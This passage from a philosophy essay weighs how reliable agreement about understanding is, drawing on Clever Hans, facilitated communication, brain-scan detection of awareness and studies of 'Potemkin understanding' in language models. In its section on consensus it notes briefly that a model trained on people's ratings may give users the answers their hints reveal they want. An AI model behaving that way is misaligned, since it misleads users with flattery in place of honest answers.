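STOC's video rule is different because reviewers use it to find out whether authors understand their proofs. A person can sign a correct proof and accept responsibility for it without understanding it. That person has the kind of standing that Fenoglio says a language model lacks. If understanding were only a matter of standing, the organisers would have had no reason to worry about such a person. Brandom could reply that requiring a video is a way of asking for reasons, and that authors who can't give any lose their entitlement to the claim. That is true, but they lose it because they lacked an ability before they recorded the video.

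A language model could probably explain many of these proofs fluently too. We have long experience of what else a person who gives a good explanation can probably do, such as spot a gap or adapt the argument to a new problem. We have much less such experience with models, and it goes out of date whenever a new one appears. STOC requires a human speaker, so its reviewers won't have to judge a talk given by a model, but Ana and Tom would. Even if they both admired the talk, they would still have to find out how the model had produced it.

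## When agreement about understanding has been wrong

People have often agreed about what someone or something understood and later changed their minds. In 1904, many Berliners believed that a horse could do arithmetic. In the 1990s, families and teachers in several countries believed that disabled children who barely spoke were typing full sentences. Doctors have agreed that certain patients with brain injuries couldn't understand speech, but brain scans have shown that some of them could.

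An agreement is a *misleading consensus* if the people who share it would withdraw it if they learned how they had reached it. Suppose ten dinner guests agree that a wine is expensive, then learn that they all relied on the label, which their host had printed himself. They will take back their judgment. The wine might still be expensive, so a misleading consensus can be true by luck.

Both sides of the dispute about AI can accept this definition without yet saying what makes an attribution true. Defenders of the mechanistic view can say that the guests withdraw their claim because they realise they were responding to the label rather than the wine. Defenders of the practice-based view can say that taking back a claim when its support fails is an ordinary part of making claims, as it was for Ben with the number 91.

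### The horse that did arithmetic

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching his horse Hans with primary school methods. To teach multiplication, he pushed balls along a rod in pairs and asked how many pairs there were. Hans tapped the answers with a hoof. In time, Hans seemed able to read, spell, name the day of the week for a date and identify which note spoiled a chord.

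Pfungst (1911) describes in *Clever Hans* how people came to believe that a horse could think. Thousands of spectators looked for a signal to Hans and found none. The most impressive evidence was that he could answer when his owner, von Osten, was away. The zoologist and traveller Schillings arrived as a sceptic but changed his mind after Hans answered him correctly with no one else present. Several reputable scientists then said publicly that the horse could think, though others still suspected fraud.

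In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, signed a report on the horse Hans. One had watched the head of Hans's owner, von Osten, another his right hand, and so on. They reported finding no tricks and ruled out unintentional signs of any familiar kind. They didn't say that Hans could think, but many people thought they had.

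That autumn Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst ran tests in which the questioner sometimes knew the answer and sometimes didn't. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both.

| What Hans had to do | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number on a card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
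| Find a written word in a row of words | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Count balls on a rod | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans got 89% of the answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. Pfungst eventually found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Schillings and Pfungst also made these movements without knowing it. Once Pfungst could make them on purpose, he could get Hans to tap any number without asking him anything.

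People had attributed too much understanding to Hans, and better tests of his behaviour corrected the mistake. Pfungst discovered a mechanism, but it depended on the questioner's head movements, and he found it without any information about the horse's brain.

Testing alone wouldn't have been enough, because von Osten had done tests too, and their results had followed his own expectations. He thought Hans could hear questions he asked silently, so he tried blocking the sound with ear-muffs or a placard. Hans then got 95% of the questions wrong, but he got every one right when von Osten believed the sound could get through. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans sometimes answered correctly with the sound supposedly blocked, and did just as well when Pfungst asked nothing, even silently.

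### Who was typing?

In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports a disabled person's hand or arm while they point to letters on a keyboard. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, studied all 11 children who regularly used the method in a Finnish city. The children had severe disabilities, and most could say only a few words or none. They had used the method for one to three years, and their schools and families agreed that it was reliable. A hospital psychologist and a university clinic supported its use. School staff judged from the typed messages that six of the children had normal or superior intelligence.

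The researchers showed the children objects, pictures and words, and asked them to type what they saw. When the facilitator knew the answer, the typed response was right in 81 of 100 cases. When the facilitator didn't know, it was right or partly right in 3 of 190.

The wrong answers showed that the messages came from the facilitators. In one test the child saw a picture of a sleeping rabbit, while the facilitator saw only the word "sleeps". No pair typed anything about a rabbit, but several typed that a girl was sleeping, and one added that she was in bed and it was night. When the researcher turned the keyboard face down while the facilitator's eyes were closed, most pairs kept typing on the blank side.

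An American team had found the same thing in 1993, at a centre where the staff used the method and expected to prove that it worked. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a website critical of the method, describes the study. The facilitator and the client sometimes saw different pictures. Across 180 trials, the judges found no clear case of a client naming a picture that only the client had seen. The facilitators were devastated, because they had sincerely believed that the words were their clients' own. The clients had consented to the study through facilitated typing, but the researchers also asked parents or guardians, because consent given this way was only as reliable as the method being tested.

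Defenders of the method reply that formal tests make people anxious, and that people with autism may know a word but be unable to find it on demand. The Finnish researchers tried to allow for this by having a speech therapist the children knew run the sessions, using no screen, and accepting approximate answers. These precautions make the reply much less convincing. Some still defend the method, however. Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021), in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, point out that most controlled studies, but not all, failed to confirm that the disabled person was the author. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* also presents the method sympathetically.

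As with Hans, a behavioural test showed that people had attributed too much. But the test was about who wrote the messages, and a child who didn't write them may still understand a good deal. One girl in the Finnish study correctly described a teddy bear eating honey when she typed by herself with all ten fingers, but typed nonsense with a facilitator's help. The adults' mistaken agreement about what she could do had made her real abilities harder to notice.

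### Answering a request without moving

Doctors can make the opposite mistake with patients who have severe brain injuries. They usually test whether a patient understands speech by asking for a movement, such as opening and closing a hand. A patient who understands the request but can't move will fail every time, and every doctor who examines the patient will reach the same wrong conclusion.

In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a woman whose doctors had diagnosed a vegetative state, in which patients may open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Her brain responded to ambiguous words in a way that suggested it was processing their meaning. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Unresponsive patient plays mental tennis*, Owen didn't consider this clear evidence that she was aware. The researchers then asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through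 her house. Each request produced activity in the same brain areas as in healthy volunteers, which the researchers took as a sign that she was acting intentionally.

Critics objected that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered the activity automatically. *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) argued that further data ruled this out. Martin Monti, Owen and others answered the objection more directly in a 2010 study. They scanned 54 patients and found five who could produce such activity on request. One man used it to answer questions about his family, imagining tennis for "yes" and his house for "no", and got five out of six right. The signal to answer was the same whether the right answer was yes or no, so a trigger word couldn't explain his success.

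In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) combined results from six centres, which had used brain scans, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, or both. Of 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded in their brain activity. Doctors had been less wrong about roughly half of these 60, who already showed some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, but no visible sign that they understood requests.

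A failed test can also be weak evidence that a patient is unable to follow commands. Among 112 patients who visibly followed commands or spoke, only 43, or 38%, passed the brain test. If a motionless patient has a 50% chance of being able to follow commands, and the test misses 62% of those who can but never wrongly passes anyone else, a negative result lowers that chance only to about 38%. The share of motionless patients who responded also varied from 2% to 45% between centres, and the scans and the electrical recordings hardly agreed on which patients had responded.

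The researchers used the scanner to give patients a new way to answer a request, so this correction may support the mechanistic view less than its reliance on brain activity suggests. Owen wanted evidence that a patient was doing what someone asked, not just processing words. The researchers also knew which activity to look for because healthy volunteers had followed the same instructions. The doctors had attributed too little understanding to their patients, and they changed their minds because the scanner let patients meet an old standard for it.

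Chatbots answer questions easily, so interpretability researchers want to know how they arrive at their answers. In that respect, the researchers are more like Pfungst, who watched von Osten's head, than like Owen.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

When researchers asked GPT-4o, a chatbot model from 2024, to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, it did so clearly and correctly. But when they asked it to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. When they asked whether the word rhymed, it said no. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this kind of failure after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

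People commonly treat a good exam score as evidence that a model understands the subject. Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can catch the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise. Call an *interpretation* of a concept a function f that says of every possible example whether it is valid, and let f\* be the correct one. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if, for every interpretation f that a human might have,

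if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept, but a language model may answer them all correctly and still interpret the concept in a way no human would.

The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. But even when they had defined a concept correctly, they misclassified about 27% of examples and failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. The researchers reported the misclassification rate as 0.55, scaled so that random guessing would score 1.

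These numbers are good evidence that a correct definition was a less reliable sign of understanding in those models than it would be in a student. They are weaker evidence that no human would fail this way, since plenty of people can define the sunk cost fallacy and still not recognise it in a story. The researchers argue from examples that the tasks weren't too hard for people, but scores from people who had given correct definitions would have been more convincing. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates may not apply to current ones.

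In another test, the models judged examples they had produced themselves. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason in steps, did so in under 2%. The researchers inferred from these answers that some models internally have conflicting notions of the same concept. That would fit the "motley mix" of mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe, but an intervention would be needed to show that separate mechanisms produced the definition and the example. Behavioural tests were enough to show that people had again attributed too much understanding to the models.

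### How much a consensus is worth

How far an agreement should change your mind depends on whether people would have agreed anyway. If you start with some odds that a system understands, the rule is

odds after = odds before × P(people agree, if it understands) / P(people agree, if it doesn't)

Suppose ten judges watch a system, and each is twice as likely to say "it understands" when it does as when it doesn't. If they judge independently and all say yes, their agreement should multiply the odds that it understands by 2^10, or 1,024. If they are all reacting to the same thing, the other nine judgments add nothing to the first, and their agreement should only double the odds. If they would have seen the same thing whether or not the system understood, their agreement shouldn't change the odds at all.

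The crowd in von Osten's courtyard was like this last group, since Hans would tap correctly for anyone whose head moved at the right moment. Chatbot users also react to a shared cue, fluent and attentive prose, which has nearly always come from someone who understood what they were writing. The surveys in which most people attribute some consciousness to ChatGPT are therefore weaker evidence than the number of respondents suggests. But sceptics share cues too. Many have seen the same screenshots of silly mistakes, or repeat the same sentence about predicting the next word.

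Unlike Hans, a language model can give an answer that no user could have signalled to it, as when it proves a theorem that nobody had proved before. But in everyday conversations, users often reveal what answer they want, and a model trained on people's ratings may give it to them. Anyone can check for this as Pfungst did, by asking questions whose answers they don't know and looking them up afterwards, or by asking the same question twice with opposite hints.

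Incentives can also produce agreement without anybody lying. Parents had every reason to hope that their child was talking to them at last. Companies have an interest in making customers feel understood, which could distort agreement in the way Habermas described. But a company would have a reason to deny that its system had intentions if those intentions gave people duties towards the system.

Tests designed for ordinary people can lead us to overestimate or underestimate understanding. Some patients were underestimated when they were asked to move a hand. A model can be overestimated because it gives a correct definition. It can also be underestimated. If it receives "unhappiness" as three tokens, it may miscount the letters, but that mistake is almost no evidence about whether it knows what unhappiness is. Millière and Buckner recommend combining interventions inside the model with methods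 from cognitive science, such as using new material and controlling for superficial cues.

Agreement is least reliable when nobody has an independent check, meaning one whose result can't come from whatever produced the agreement. Asking a child, through the facilitator, whether the facilitator is doing the typing isn't an independent check, and neither is asking a chatbot whether it understands you. Developers can train a model to say "I understand how you feel" or "I am only a program", so neither sentence is much evidence about whether it understands.

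Mechanistic evidence can be more independent, because a user's impression of a model doesn't alter the recorded activity of its network. But researchers' expectations can still affect the evidence, since they choose which features to look for and what to call them. A failed search also shows little if the method often misses things. If researchers look for a circuit that compares 30,031's factors with the student's list and don't find one, Tom shouldn't count that in his favor until he knows how often their methods find such circuits in networks that are known to have them.

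### Did practice correct itself?

Someone who thinks that facts about understanding don't depend on shared practice could use these cases as follows:

1. People agreed that Hans could add.
2. They were wrong while they agreed, and not only after they changed their minds.
3. So their agreement didn't make it true that Hans could add.
4. So whether someone or something understands is independent of our practice.

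The first three steps are hard to deny if "people" means those who had been convinced. Nobody now thinks that Hans could add, even before Pfungst published his results. The cases therefore refute the view that whatever a community currently agrees on is true.

But the last step doesn't follow, because a practice includes ways of checking people's opinions as well as the opinions they have at a given moment. A teacher who suspects a pupil of copying will move the pupil to another desk, and Pfungst did much the same with Hans. The families in Finland already accepted that a child who is shown a picture and asked what is in it should answer about that picture. Doctors already counted following a request as a sign of understanding. On this account, people discovered by their own standards that they had applied a word wrongly, much as Shanahan thinks public evidence changed people's minds about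 octopuses.

This describes well how the corrections happened, but it is less successful with errors that nobody could have corrected at the time. A patient in 1950 might have understood everything her doctors said but been unable to move at all. Suppose her doctors followed the best standards of their day and judged that she didn't understand them, and she died without anybody finding out, because no scanner existed. It seems plain that they were wrong about her. A defender of practice can say that they would have withdrawn their verdict if they had been able to scan her. That is probably true, but it depends on a fact about her that her doctors' practice didn't create and couldn't detect.

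The defender can accept this and treat understanding like roadworthiness, where practice sets the standard and the patient's condition determines whether she met it. This is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that other people conferred understanding on her as a status. It doesn't fully support the mechanistic view either, because the doctors missed an *ability*, which they could have recognised from her behaviour if she had been able to move a finger.

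To decide between the two views, we would need a case in which people know how their agreement came about, have applied all their own standards correctly, and are still wrong. The remaining supporters of facilitated communication have heard about the tests and haven't withdrawn their claim, but they aren't such a case, because they still say that the words are the disabled person's own. They share the critics' standard and dispute whether the tests were fair. If they said instead that it didn't matter who wrote the messages, they would no longer be disagreeing with the critics about authorship.

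An AI system could provide a better case. Imagine a model that passes every behavioural test anyone can devise, with no cues from users and no gap between its definitions and its examples. Researchers then discover that it is a Blockhead, which looks up every reply in a table. If nearly everyone stopped saying that it understood, a defender of practice could say that our standards had always covered internal processes, and a defender of mechanism could say that people had finally noticed the fact that mattered. The two views would clearly differ if people learned about the table, thought it over carefully, and still said that the machine understood. On the mechanistic view they would all be mistaken, while a defender of the practice-based view would have to say that they were right or find one of those people's own standards that they had overlooked.
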